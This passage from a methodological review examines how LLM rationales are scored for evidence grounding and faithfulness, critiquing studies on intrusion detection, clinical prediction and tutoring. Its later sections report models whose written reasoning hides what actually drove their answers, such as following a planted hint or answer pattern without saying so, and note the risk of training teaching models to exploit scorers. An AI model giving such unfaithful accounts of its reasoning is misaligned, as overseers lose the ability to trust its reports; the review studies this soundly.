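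The model's assumptions about normal traffic may also be wrong for the network it is analysing. Mahar and colleagues set their tools to send both normal and attack traffic at about 450 packets per second, although they report that attack flows still had higher measured rates. Malik and colleagues used LIME to explain why their best classifier had labelled one flow as normal. The feature that counted most towards "normal" was a very high number of packets per flow, above 10,021. This example covers only one flow and one classifier, but a language model could easily have cited the same number as a sign of attack. That accurate citation would earn credit for evidence grounding under Zhou and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to cite a real feature but not to interpret it correctly.

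### What the framework changed

These are the results for Llama 70B under all four prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Evidence | Faithfulness | Structure | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers', without framework | 89.5% | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Researchers', with framework | 90.9% | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| ChatGPT's, without framework | 91.0% | 1.66 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.62 |
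| ChatGPT's, with framework | 92.2% | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.74 |

The framework raised every score for every model that Zhou and colleagues tested. Small models started lower and gained more points. With the researchers' prompts, Llama 3B went from 0.78 to 1.08 for faithfulness, from 0.84 to 1.20 for structure and from 0.76 to 1.05 for taxonomy, gains of 38% to 43%.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the reasoning gains as up to 40% in small models and 8% to 12% in larger ones, compared with accuracy gains of about 1% to 5%. They conclude that structured prompting mainly improves the explanations. Their ranges for reasoning gains are slightly too narrow, since Gemma 2B's faithfulness score rose by 46% and ChatGPT-5.1 gained only 6% to 7% with ChatGPT's prompts.

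Comparing reasoning with accuracy also leaves out recall, which the researchers' prompts raised from 0.69 to 0.76 for Llama 3B. The model caught 7 more of every 100 attacks, which could matter more to a security team than a better-organised explanation.

In the table for Llama 70B, ChatGPT's prompt without the framework did slightly better than the researchers' prompt with it, on accuracy and on all four dimensions. The reasoning scores of Qwen3 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and ChatGPT-5.1 follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues argue that the gains come from the framework's factors rather than a prompt's wording, because they appear whether the researchers or ChatGPT wrote the prompt. But for these stronger models, who wrote the prompt mattered at least as much as whether it used the framework. Perhaps ChatGPT's "unstructured" prompts already asked for evidence or a clear format, but readers cannot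 check because Zhou and colleagues did not publish any of the prompts.

They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. Removing the evidence factors caused the largest falls in evidence grounding and faithfulness. Removing the format and step-by-step instructions mainly lowered the structure scores. Without the scope limits, models made more unsupported assumptions, especially when interpreting numerical traffic patterns.

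All of this is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues give no scores for the ablation. They also do not name the models or say how many explanations the reviewers read in the ablation. They conclude that evidence grounding and scope limits were the most influential factors, but a reader cannot judge how large the differences were.

### Do higher scores mean better reasoning?

The prompt tells the model to cite features, avoid assumptions, use a three-part format and match a known type of attack, and reviewers using the rubric award points for nearly the same things. A model that followed instructions better would score higher even if its analysis of the traffic had not improved.

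This problem is worst for structural compliance, which tests little besides instruction following. A model can't avoid inventing claims just by adopting a format, and telling it not to make things up doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The rise in faithfulness is therefore the most interesting of the four results, although a model could also raise its faithfulness score by making fewer and vaguer claims.

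Zhou and colleagues still have some evidence that a prompt can produce explanations in a predictable form with the relevant numbers in them, which helps an analyst who has to check hundreds of alerts. To support a claim about reasoning, they would need to measure an outcome that the prompt does not mention, such as whether analysts who read the structured explanations were better at spotting the model's wrong labels.

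The structure scores are also strangely high without the framework. Llama 70B averaged 1.54 for structure with the researchers' unstructured prompt, its best score on any dimension. It is hard to see why the model would usually write an observation, evidence and a conclusion if nobody had told it to. The reviewers may have given credit for any orderly explanation, which is a broader criterion than the definition of structure.

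#### The reviewers

The two researchers who scored the explanations also helped write the prompts and knew what the framework was meant to achieve. Zhou and colleagues do not report blinding them to which prompt produced each explanation. Blinding would have been difficult because the three-part format reveals which prompt was used. The team could have recruited outside reviewers, or removed the headings before anyone scored evidence and faithfulness.

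The two reviewers agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for structure, 0.87 for evidence, 0.84 for faithfulness and 0.82 for taxonomy. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the improvements do not depend on subjective interpretation. The agreement is good evidence that the reviewers applied the criteria in the same way, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. If both expected the structured prompt to win, both could have scored it too generously and still agreed.

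Zhou and colleagues also don't say how many explanations the reviewers scored. Eleven models, four prompts and 400 rows make 17,600 explanations, which would take each reviewer about 290 hours at one minute per explanation. The reviewers may have scored a sample, but without knowing how many they scored, nobody can calculate the uncertainty in the averages.

The four scores also move together surprisingly closely. The framework raised Llama 70B's score on every dimension by exactly 0.14 with the researchers' prompts and by exactly 0.12 with ChatGPT's. GPT-OSS 20B had the same gains. If the reviewers were judging four separate qualities, some would probably improve more than others, especially since the ablation found that different factors affected different dimensions. The reviewers' general impression of each answer may have influenced all four scores.

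#### Percentages on an ordinal scale

A percentage gain is meaningful only on a scale with a meaningful zero and equal steps, and an ordinal scale guarantees neither. If the reviewers had recorded the same judgments of the same explanations as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, Llama 3B's faithfulness score would have risen from 1.78 to 2.08, a gain of 17% instead of 38%.

The claim that small models benefit most also depends on how the benefit is measured. Llama 3B gained more points for faithfulness than Llama 70B, 0.30 compared with 0.14. But if the maximum score is 2, Llama 70B gained slightly more relative to its room for improvement. It closed 27% of its 0.52-point gap to a perfect score, while Llama 3B closed 25% of its 1.22-point gap.

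The comparison between reasoning and accuracy has a similar flaw, because a model that is already right 89.5% of the time cannot improve its accuracy by 40%. Llama 70B's accuracy rose by 1.6% in relative terms and its faithfulness score by 9.5%, which makes the framework seem to improve reasoning six times as much as accuracy. But its errors fell by 13% and the gap between its faithfulness score and the maximum fell by 27%, so by this measure reasoning improved about twice as much.

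The safest way to report ordinal scores is to give the number of explanations at each level. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the explanations scored 1 and half scored 2, or that three-quarters were perfect (2) and a quarter were worthless (0), which a security team would want to know.

#### Gaps in the reporting

Zhou and colleagues announce a fifth reasoning measure, confidence calibration, which normally means how well a model's stated certainty matches how often it is right. One of the 16 factors is an instruction to acknowledge uncertainty, and the text introducing the reasoning results lists confidence among five measures. However, the results table and the list of kappa values include only the other four. This omission is unfortunate because a reliable statement of confidence would help an analyst decide which alerts to check first.

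The methods section also lists Gemma models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that do not appear in the results, and it omits Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B, which the results include.

Several of the reported accuracies don't fit a test set of 400 rows. Each correct answer adds 0.25 percentage points, so a model can score 90.75% or 91%, but not the 90.9% reported for Llama 70B. Averaging over two runs would explain these figures, as would leaving out rows where a model gave no usable answer, but Zhou and colleagues mention neither. This matters because the accuracy gains are small. Llama 70B's rise of 1.4 points is about six rows, and the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% on 400 rows is about three points either way. Accuracy rose for every model, which makes pure chance less likely, although all the models were tested on the same rows.

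#### Reasoning scores and accuracy together

Zhou and colleagues warn that a model can keep its accuracy while its explanations get worse, but their own comparisons between models show little sign of this. The five strongest models rank in the same order on accuracy and on faithfulness, from Gemma 27B at the bottom to ChatGPT-5.1 at the top, whoever wrote the prompt. The faithfulness scores would therefore have added nothing for someone choosing between these five. Mistral-7B illustrates the warning better, because it had a high F1 but explained its answers poorly on the Nairobi messages.

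The warning is about individual answers, so averages for a whole model cannot test it. Zhou and colleagues do not report reasoning scores separately for correct and incorrect labels. Llama 70B's average of 1.48 for faithfulness could come mostly from well-explained correct labels and badly explained incorrect ones, or it could include many correct labels with poor explanations. The reviewers had both the dataset's label and the model's label for every explanation they scored, so they could have counted the correct labels with poor explanations without reading anything more.

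## Evidence grounding

To score evidence grounding, an evaluator has to make four checks:

- Specificity: does the rationale cite something specific?
- Existence: is the cited thing in the input?
- Relevance: does it bear on the label?
- Inference: does the model's conclusion follow from it?

A rationale can pass any of these checks and fail the next. Suppose four models correctly label the invented UDP record above as an attack, and each gives one reason:

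| Rationale | Specificity | Existence | Relevance | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The traffic looks abnormal." | Fail | | | |
| "Every packet has the SYN flag set." | Pass | Fail | | |
| "The destination address is 10.0.0.9." | Pass | Pass | Fail | |
| "The port is receiving 16,000 kilobits per second, which no legitimate service needs." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

SYN flags belong to TCP, so a UDP record cannot contain them. The destination address is real, but normal traffic to that machine would have the same address. The data rate is real and relevant, but a high-resolution video stream can have a similar rate.

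A program can often check existence by searching the input for the cited evidence. Relevance and inference are harder to check because the evaluator needs to know what distinguishes an attack from ordinary traffic. Zhou and colleagues' definition of evidence grounding covers only specificity and existence.

### Checking the quotation and the argument separately

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses medical records to predict whether a patient will die within a year of leaving hospital, or whether a young child will later be diagnosed with autism or ADHD. A language model then writes a rationale with five factors. Each factor has a summary, an exact quotation from a clinical note, the note's ID number and a short piece of reasoning. A closing paragraph combines the five factors.

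The children's records average more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so checking every claim against the whole record would take far too long. Li and colleagues instead split the checking into two stages.

A program checks that the patient's record contains a note with the cited ID, then searches that note for the quoted words. It ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, and accepts a quotation if the best match scores at least 90 out of 100. If the model has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, each part has to match.

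The 90-point threshold allows stray punctuation, but it also allows some changes that matter. One of the system's quotations is "Creatinine on admission was 3.8 from baseline 2.5-3.3." Creatinine is a measure of kidney function. If the model had miscopied 3.8 as 5.8, the quotation would still have scored 98 and passed. An evaluator could fix this by requiring numbers and negations to match exactly.

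GPT-4o then judges the reasoning using the rationale but not the patient's record. For each factor, it checks whether the reasoning follows from the quotation and whether it adds facts that the quotation does not contain. It checks the closing paragraph in a similar way. In total there are 22 checks, four for each of five factors and two for the closing paragraph, and a rationale must pass all of them.

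These are some of the pass rates for predicting death within a year:

| Model | What it received | Quotations pass | Reasoning passes | All 22 checks pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full record | 9.0% | 67.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | EviGen's selected passages | 72.6% | 81.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Full record | 28.5% | 94.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | EviGen's selected passages | 55.7% | 94.2% | 52.5% |

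The reasoning column covers only rationales whose quotations passed, so multiplying it by the quotation column gives the final column. Qwen3-32B reasoned well when its quotations passed, but it usually got at least one wrong. These quotation errors were the model's main problem, and a judge who read only its arguments would have missed them.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a rationale with an independent 98% chance of passing each of the 22 checks would pass all of them only 64% of the time. The rationales behind a 58.8% pass rate could therefore have failed because of one small slip each or several invented quotations each. Publishing the number of failed checks per rationale would help distinguish these cases.

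An exact quotation can also support only part of a claim. In one sample report, the model quotes a note about a patient's changing weight, then describes "fluctuating weight and declining exercise tolerance". The quotation doesn't mention exercise. EviGen includes a small verifier model that flags suspicious steps for clinicians, and it flagged this one.

The verifier passed the report's other 26 steps, but at least one of them looks weak. In that step, the model cites a quotation that staff stopped a diabetic patient's usual treatment and adjusted insulin doses to blood sugar readings as a possible sign of poor blood sugar control. Hospitals commonly manage inpatients' diabetes this way, so the quotation is little evidence of poor control. GPT-4o's instructions to judge internal coherence and ignore medical correctness would not help much here either.

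#### Measuring relevance

Neither stage checks whether a quoted fact matters to the prediction. EviGen assesses relevance earlier, when a predictor trained on patients' outcomes selects passages and estimates how much each one raised or lowered the predicted risk.

To test how well EviGen selects passages, Li and colleagues had models predict death from only five passages per patient. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3-32B scored 0.803 with EviGen's passages and 0.589 with passages chosen because their wording resembled a list of known risk factors.

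This test is useful because it defines relevance by whether the evidence helps to separate the labels. However, a passage can predict an outcome without explaining it. Li and colleagues' prompt includes instructions for writing about standard template text, presumably because the predictor sometimes selects it, and a clinician would learn little from a rationale that quoted such text.

The test also concerns the passages' value as evidence, not whether a quotation influenced a particular answer. Evaluators can investigate that influence by masking the quoted words and rerunning the model.

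### Scoring support with an entailment model

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) score how well the evidence supports a model's reasoning, without requiring quotations. They trained language models to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer bar exam questions, rewarding them for correct answers and for reasoning that agreed with the evidence.

To measure agreement, they used a natural language inference model. It reads a passage and a claim, and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim (supports it), contradicts it or does neither. The score is:

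support = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

If the probabilities are 0.80 for entailment and 0.05 for contradiction, support is 0.75. The score runs from −1 to 1.

A hospital record is too long to compare with the reasoning all at once. The program therefore joins the patient's main complaint and medical history to one other section, such as a scan report, and scores the reasoning against the combined text. It repeats this for every section and keeps the score furthest from zero. Reasoning that scores above 0.5 counts as grounded, below −0.5 as contradicted, and anything between as weak.

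Tamo and colleagues divide each of these three levels by whether the answer is correct, which gives six categories. The rates below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the bar exam, before and after training. The paper reports three of the rates directly, and the other three are calculated by subtraction from its published totals.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Evidence-based: 18.8% → 41.0% | Grounded error: 6.8% → 22.2% |
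| Weak | Weakly supported: 25.6% → 15.4% | Unsupported error: 25.6% → 11.1% |
| Contradicted | Lucky guess: 12.8% → 4.3% | Hallucination: 10.3% → 6.0% |

A "lucky guess" in this table is narrower than a lucky hit because it includes only correct answers whose reasoning contradicts the evidence. If the reasoning is merely unsupported, the correct answer is "weakly supported".

The share of correct answers that evidence supports is:

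evidence-based / (evidence-based + weakly supported + lucky guesses)

The share of correct answers with well-supported reasoning rose from about 33% (18.8 / 57.3) before training to about 68% (41.0 / 60.7) after. The denominator is accuracy, since it includes every correct answer. Accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from better-supported reasoning behind correct answers.

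However, the number of wrong answers that counted as grounded also more than tripled after training, from about 8 to about 26, and their share of all wrong answers rose from 16% to 57%. Training evidently taught the model to write reasoning that agrees with the legal passage, whether or not it leads to the right answer. These counts are small, and they assume a test of 117 questions, which fits the reported percentages, although the paper gives 173.

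A wrong answer can get a high entailment score because a passage entails any accurate restatement of itself. A model could state the rule on self-defence correctly, misapply it to the facts and still score highly on most of its sentences. The entailment score is a reasonable test of whether reasoning agrees with its sources, but an evaluator needs another test for whether the answer follows from the rule.

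Training against a score can also teach a model to exploit that score's weaknesses. Tamo and colleagues checked for this on the medical task by rescoring five models with a different inference model. The evidence-supported share still rose for all five, by 1.0 to 15.5 points. The gains were smaller than under the original scorer, possibly because the second scorer had no medical training. This result makes it less likely that the models were exploiting weaknesses specific to the original scorer, though both scorers would reward restatement.

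### Counting mentions and counting defects

A simpler method is to count how much of the evidence a rationale mentions. Sadia, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *OmicSync*, do this for a system that divides a tissue sample into regions using gene activity, protein levels and microscope images. For each spot it explains, the language model Llama 3.3 70B receives a list of evidence that includes marker genes or proteins. The grounding rate is:

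markers supplied and mentioned / all markers supplied

If the list has five markers and the rationale mentions four, the rate is 0.8. However, a model can score 1.0 by copying the list, and adding invented markers would not lower its score, since the formula counts only supplied markers.

Sadia and colleagues tested five prompts on the same 40 spots. Three prompts had a perfect grounding rate, but one of these, which asked why the system preferred a region to the runner-up, scored 0.650 for describing the neighbouring spots correctly. A prompt about whether to trust the assignment had a grounding rate of 0.074 because it directed the model to uncertainty instead of markers. Those rationales may have answered their question well, so the grounding rate mostly reflects what the prompt asked for.

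A training experiment gives a further reason for doubt. The system drew a region at random, in proportion to the probabilities it had assigned, and asked the language model to justify it. The grounding rate averaged about 0.98. In the earlier test, only 9 of the 40 spots had a favoured region with a probability of 35% or more, so many of these regions were probably not the system's best guess. The language model could mention the markers just as easily when defending an unlikely region.

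An evaluator can improve the measure by also computing precision, the share of mentioned markers that were in the supplied list. Precision would penalise invented markers, but a model that copied the list exactly would still score 1.0 on both measures. To avoid rewarding such copying, the evaluator has to assess what each marker contributes to the argument.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning*, count defects instead. Their questionnaire is for experts who judge a model's reasoning about proteins, chemical reactions and crystals. On the evidence-grounding axis, experts check whether the things the model cites appear in the input, and classify each defect by severity. A minor defect is a peripheral slip. A major defect is substantive, such as misreading the input and treating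 the misreading as fact. A critical defect is a fabrication. A table turns the counts into a score:

| Defects | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None, with at least one claim verified | 10 |
| Minor only: 1, 2, 3, or 4 and more | 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| Major, none critical: 1, 2, 3, or 4 and more | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| One critical, no major | 3 |
| One critical, at least one major | 2 |
| Two or more critical, or the main conclusion depends on a fabrication | 1 |
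| No checkable claim | Not applicable |

Experts also receive a fact sheet for each item, so even those who don't know the notation can easily check whether cited evidence exists in the input. From the sheet for one crystal, they can see that the input lists seven atoms, numbered 0 to 6, so any mention of atom 7 is a fabrication.

The form favors rationales that cite less evidence, which is the opposite of the grounding rate's bias. Citing more evidence does not raise the score and creates more chances for error, so a rationale with one correct citation scores 10, while one with 50 correct citations and a minor slip scores 9. Tang and colleagues partly compensate with a separate coherence axis, on which experts look for padding and observations that the argument never uses.

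Separate axes also help when a model misinterprets real evidence. One protein in the questionnaire slows cell division. A model cites a cluster of positively charged amino acids, which can occur in DNA-binding proteins, and concludes that the protein controls gene activity. According to the fact sheet, the protein has such clusters but no real DNA-binding motif. The citation passes the existence check because the clusters are real, and the experts can penalise the faulty inference under scientific plausibility.

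### Whole-rationale ratings and claim-by-claim checks

A rater can give a whole rationale one grounding score, as Zhou and colleagues' reviewers did, or check each claim. A single score is quicker and lets the rater consider whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. But raters can easily overlook an invented detail in a fluent explanation, and the score does not show where the problem is.

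Overall ratings are particularly uninformative when raters cannot see the input. In a pilot study by Li and colleagues, seven medical students rated rationales without seeing the patients' records, so they had to assume that the quotations were genuine. EviGen's rationales scored 3.12 out of 5 for trust, and ordinary explanations scored 3.10. These ratings can help a designer choose a format, but they cannot establish whether the quotations appear in the records.

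*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) evaluates reasoned answers to questions about supplied passages one step at a time. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 answers, marking a step as faithful only if the passages supported every claim in it or the claims followed logically from them. Of the answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct conclusion. The researchers chose answers on which model judges had disagreed, so this proportion may not hold for typical answers.

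Step-level labels also identify the kind of mistake. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, 46.2% of the unfaithful steps contained unsupported claims. Others contradicted a passage, attached a fact to the wrong person or thing, or overlooked evidence. A developer would fix these mistakes in different ways, but a single low score would not distinguish them.

A judge model can check individual claims without seeing them one at a time. Pham and colleagues had models label every step in one pass, then label each step separately with only the earlier steps for context. Gemma-4-31B did better in one pass, with an F1 of 77.5 against 67.3, while Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better one step at a time, with 75.6 against 74.6. Both fell to about 69 without a list of error types, so providing that list seems to help more reliably than changing how the steps are presented.

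After checking the claims, the evaluator has to combine the results, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose a rationale makes ten claims, of which nine are sound. The remaining claim could be a trivial slip, or it could be a fabrication on which the whole conclusion depends:

| Rule | Trivial slip | Fabrication behind the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must pass | Fail | Fail |
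| Share of claims supported | 90% | 90% |
| Defect-count questionnaire | 9 out of 10 | 1 out of 10 |

Only the questionnaire distinguishes the two cases, but it relies on an expert to judge severity. That judgement is probably worth the effort for a security team or a clinician, since a fabricated attack or symptom could change what they do next.

### Evidence the rationale leaves out

Most grounding checks start from the claims in a rationale, so they cannot detect omitted evidence. A model could cite three accurate facts that suggest an attack, omit five that suggest normal traffic, and still pass these checks.

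EviGen's GPT-4o judge cannot find such omissions because it is not given the record. Tamo and colleagues' inference model compares the reasoning with every section of a record, but the scoring rule can ignore sections that conflict with it. Suppose the support scores are 0.9 for a scan report, −0.8 for a heart tracing and −0.7 for a physical examination. The rule keeps only the 0.9 and classifies the reasoning as grounded. Tamo and colleagues also report the average across sections, which here would be −0.2 and at least alert an evaluator to the disagreement.

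Pham and colleagues include an error type called evidence neglect, which covers a step that wrongly claims information is missing. But if the model silently ignores the information, there may be no step for an annotator to mark.

A better approach is to list the important evidence for and against each label before reading the rationale, then check whether the rationale addresses both. Expert fact sheets like Tang and colleagues' could include such a list. EviGen could supply part of the list automatically, because its predictor also identifies passages that lower the predicted risk. An evaluator could require the rationale to mention the strongest of these passages.

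### Background knowledge

A sound rationale often needs facts that are not in the input. One of EviGen's examples quotes a note that a child was born at 32 weeks, then explains that very premature birth is a recognised risk factor for ADHD. The child's record doesn't include this medical fact, but without it the quotation would have no connection to the prediction.

Evaluators differ in how they treat such claims. Pham and colleagues count outside knowledge as an error, which is reasonable because they kept only questions that the passages could answer. This led them to discard 65% and 52% of the material in two sets of exam questions. Tang and colleagues let experts accept a claim that standard scientific knowledge confirms. EviGen's judge must decide whether the reasoning introduces "facts not present" in the quotation, such as diagnoses, dates and severity. Two judges could reasonably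 disagree about whether a general medical fact should count.

The clearest solution is to separate a rationale's claims about the particular case from its claims about the world. "This child was born at 32 weeks" needs support from the record, while "Very premature birth raises the risk of ADHD" needs support from medical research. A false generalisation should count against the inference even if the rationale quotes the record perfectly. Zhou and colleagues' rubric penalises unsupported additions under faithfulness, so their reviewers would need the same distinction to avoid marking down a model for using accurate medical knowledge that isn't in the record.

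## Faithfulness to the input and to the model's own decision

The reviewers in Zhou and colleagues' study needed only the traffic record and the explanation to score input faithfulness. They would have had to rerun the model on altered input to find out whether an explanation describes how the model reached its label.

Suppose the prompt for the invented UDP record also contains a note from a colleague: "Probably an attack." Two models answer "attack" and write the same explanation: "The flow sends 2,000 packets per second, so this is an attack." An evaluator then reruns both models on two altered prompts:

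| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original record with the note | Attack | Attack |
| Packet counts and rates cut to a hundredth | Normal | Attack |
| Note removed, record unchanged | Attack | Normal |

Model A's label depended on the packet rate, as its explanation implies, while Model B's depended on the note, which its explanation leaves out. Both explanations are fully faithful to the input, because the record does list 2,000 packets per second, but only Model A's is causally faithful. The two texts are identical, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by reading them.

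Researchers often treat a readable explanation as an account of the model's decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central method or safety claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's actual reasoning. This mistake is easier to make because "faithfulness" can mean faithfulness to the input or to the model's own decision. For example, *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a "faithfulness" reward that a judge assigns from the text alone.

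### What a reader can detect

A reader can sometimes tell from the text alone that a rationale is causally unfaithful. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It miscalculates the third side as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm to the other two sides and gives the correct answer, 30 cm. The written steps cannot have produced that answer, so the model must have used computation it did not write down.

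A reader can't tell from an explanation's coherence whether it describes how the model reached its answer. When researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found it combining ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which handled "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as children learn at school. That method is correct, so a reader would find nothing wrong with the explanation.

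Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: changing a step can change the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning is not a cover for some other cause.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logical correctness.

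Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, because a model that makes a bad inference and reports it accurately has still described its decision. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness is not strictly required. The other three are useful because a rationale can meet one and fail another, and different tests check different conditions.

### Degrees of faithfulness

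Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluators should grade explanations by how faithful they are instead of sorting them into faithful and unfaithful. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful in every case.

The addition example shows why faithfulness needs a graded scale. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account left out the lookup but was partly right, because the model also calculated. A pass-or-fail test would treat this account the same as one that was entirely made up. Evaluators can grade a single rationale by how much the cited evidence changed the model's predicted probability, or grade a model by how often its rationales pass a test.

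An explanation must still be able to fail a graded test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this and cites an earlier finding that some methods give the same explanations even after researchers randomise the model's weights. Such explanations cannot be about what the model learned, however sensible they look.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that scores for correctness or completeness cannot also measure causal faithfulness. A model can give the right diagnosis and list every important finding, yet have based its answer on something else. Checking more items against the patient's record would not expose this, because a checklist covers only what the model wrote. They conclude that measuring causal faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing the input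 or the reasoning and observing the effect on the answer.

This argument seems right, and it applies equally to the four-part rubric. Stricter reviewers or more detailed score levels would improve the measurement of input faithfulness, but the rubric would still not measure anything causal.

### Deleting the cited evidence

DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test is the simplest intervention. Let x be the input, r the evidence that the rationale cites, y the model's original label, and p the probability that the model gives that label:

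comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency count in the rationale's favour.

The formulas were designed for highlighted words, so an evaluator with a written rationale must first work out which parts of the input it cites. Suppose a model gives the UDP record a 0.92 probability of being an attack and cites the packet rate. The evaluator blanks out the rate, and the probability falls only to 0.90. Comprehensiveness is 0.02, which suggests that the rate hardly mattered. But the record still lists 60,000 packets in 30 seconds, from which the model can calculate the rate. If the evaluator blanks out the packet count too and the probability falls to 0.45, comprehensiveness is 0.47.

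The same problem arises when evaluators delete steps from the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Afolabi and colleagues removed individual steps from three models' answers to multiple-choice medical questions. Removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of steps, and it improved answers about as often as it harmed them. Jiang and colleagues point out that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats something elsewhere in the reasoning. Most of the reasoning may therefore have been unnecessary, or the share of steps that matter in combination could be much higher than 10%.

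Deletion scores and agreement with human highlights conflicted in DeYoung and colleagues' comparison of attention and LIME, but they do not always conflict. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared versions of small hate speech classifiers. On English posts, the version with the highest comprehensiveness scored 0.141 for overlap with human highlights, while the highest overlap score was 0.557. On Portuguese comments, one version scored highest on both measures.

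#### SHAP and the sentences that models pick

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, used deletion to compare language models' own choice of evidence with SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a score. They studied transcripts of 15-minute segments of mathematics lessons, for which experts had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7.

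The researchers trained eight small models to predict the ratings and used SHAP to find the ten most influential sentences in each segment. They also prompted nine larger language models to rate the segments and, in a separate prompt, to list the numbers of the ten most influential sentences. Then they deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and rescored the transcript after each deletion.

SHAP and the language models each chose ten sentences as evidence, but their lists shared only one or two on average. Deleting SHAP's choices changed the small models' scores much more than deleting the language models' choices, so Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful.

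That comparison is unfair to the language models. SHAP calculated its lists for the small models, while each language model was listing the sentences behind its own rating. A language model could describe its own decision perfectly and still fail to predict what would influence a different model.

It is fairer to compare how far each model's score moved when it lost the sentences on its own list. The average change per deletion was about 0.018 points for the eight small models, whose sentences were chosen with SHAP, and 0.017 for the nine language models, which chose their own. The largest shift, 0.039, came from a language model, Qwen3 235B. Deleting random sentences of similar length changed its score by only −0.004, so its list did contain sentences that affected its score. Deleting the sentences on Mistral Small's list changed its score by only 0.003, compared with 0.002 for random sentences.

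These averages probably understate the influence of both kinds of list. Bueno and colleagues kept the sign of each change, so a sentence that raised the rating and one that lowered it could cancel out. SHAP also has an advantage in any deletion test because it estimates importance from how a score changes when parts of the input are missing.

Bueno and colleagues found better evidence for SHAP when they applied the small models' lists to the language models. Deleting the top sentence often caused a large, immediate shift in the language models' ratings, so SHAP had found sentences that also mattered to models it wasn't explaining. But the language models supplied only sentence numbers, so none of these results directly concern written explanations.

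Deletion also produces inputs that a model would rarely receive. If an evaluator removes a teacher's question but leaves the pupil's answer, the rating might fall because the conversation no longer makes sense. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it affects large language models most, because they rely on coherent text. Deleting random sentences is a useful but imperfect control, since influential sentences may also be the ones that keep a conversation coherent.

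#### Human graders

Human explanations may also fail to reflect how a decision was made. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) studied 400 grading records in which ten expert tutors had marked essays, scored them against a rubric and cited passages as evidence. They reconstructed the overall scores from these records, then removed one component at a time. Removing the rubric information changed the reconstructed scores substantially, but removing the cited passages barely did. The researchers suggest that tutors may cite passages mainly to justify scores they have already chosen.

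The result could also have a more favourable explanation. A tutor might lower the rubric score for organisation because of a passage, then base the overall score on the rubric scores. Removing the passage from the record would then not change the overall score, because the rubric score already reflects it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to remove the passage from the essay before the tutor marked it.

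### Planting a hint

Instead of removing evidence, an evaluator can add a known influence and check whether the rationale mentions it. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the rationale acknowledges the hint.

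acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

The evaluator knows what probably caused the switch, which is rarely possible with an ordinary answer. The test changes only the prompt, so it also works on models that outsiders can use only through a commercial service.

In early versions of the test, models seldom mentioned the influence. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern but never mentioned it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

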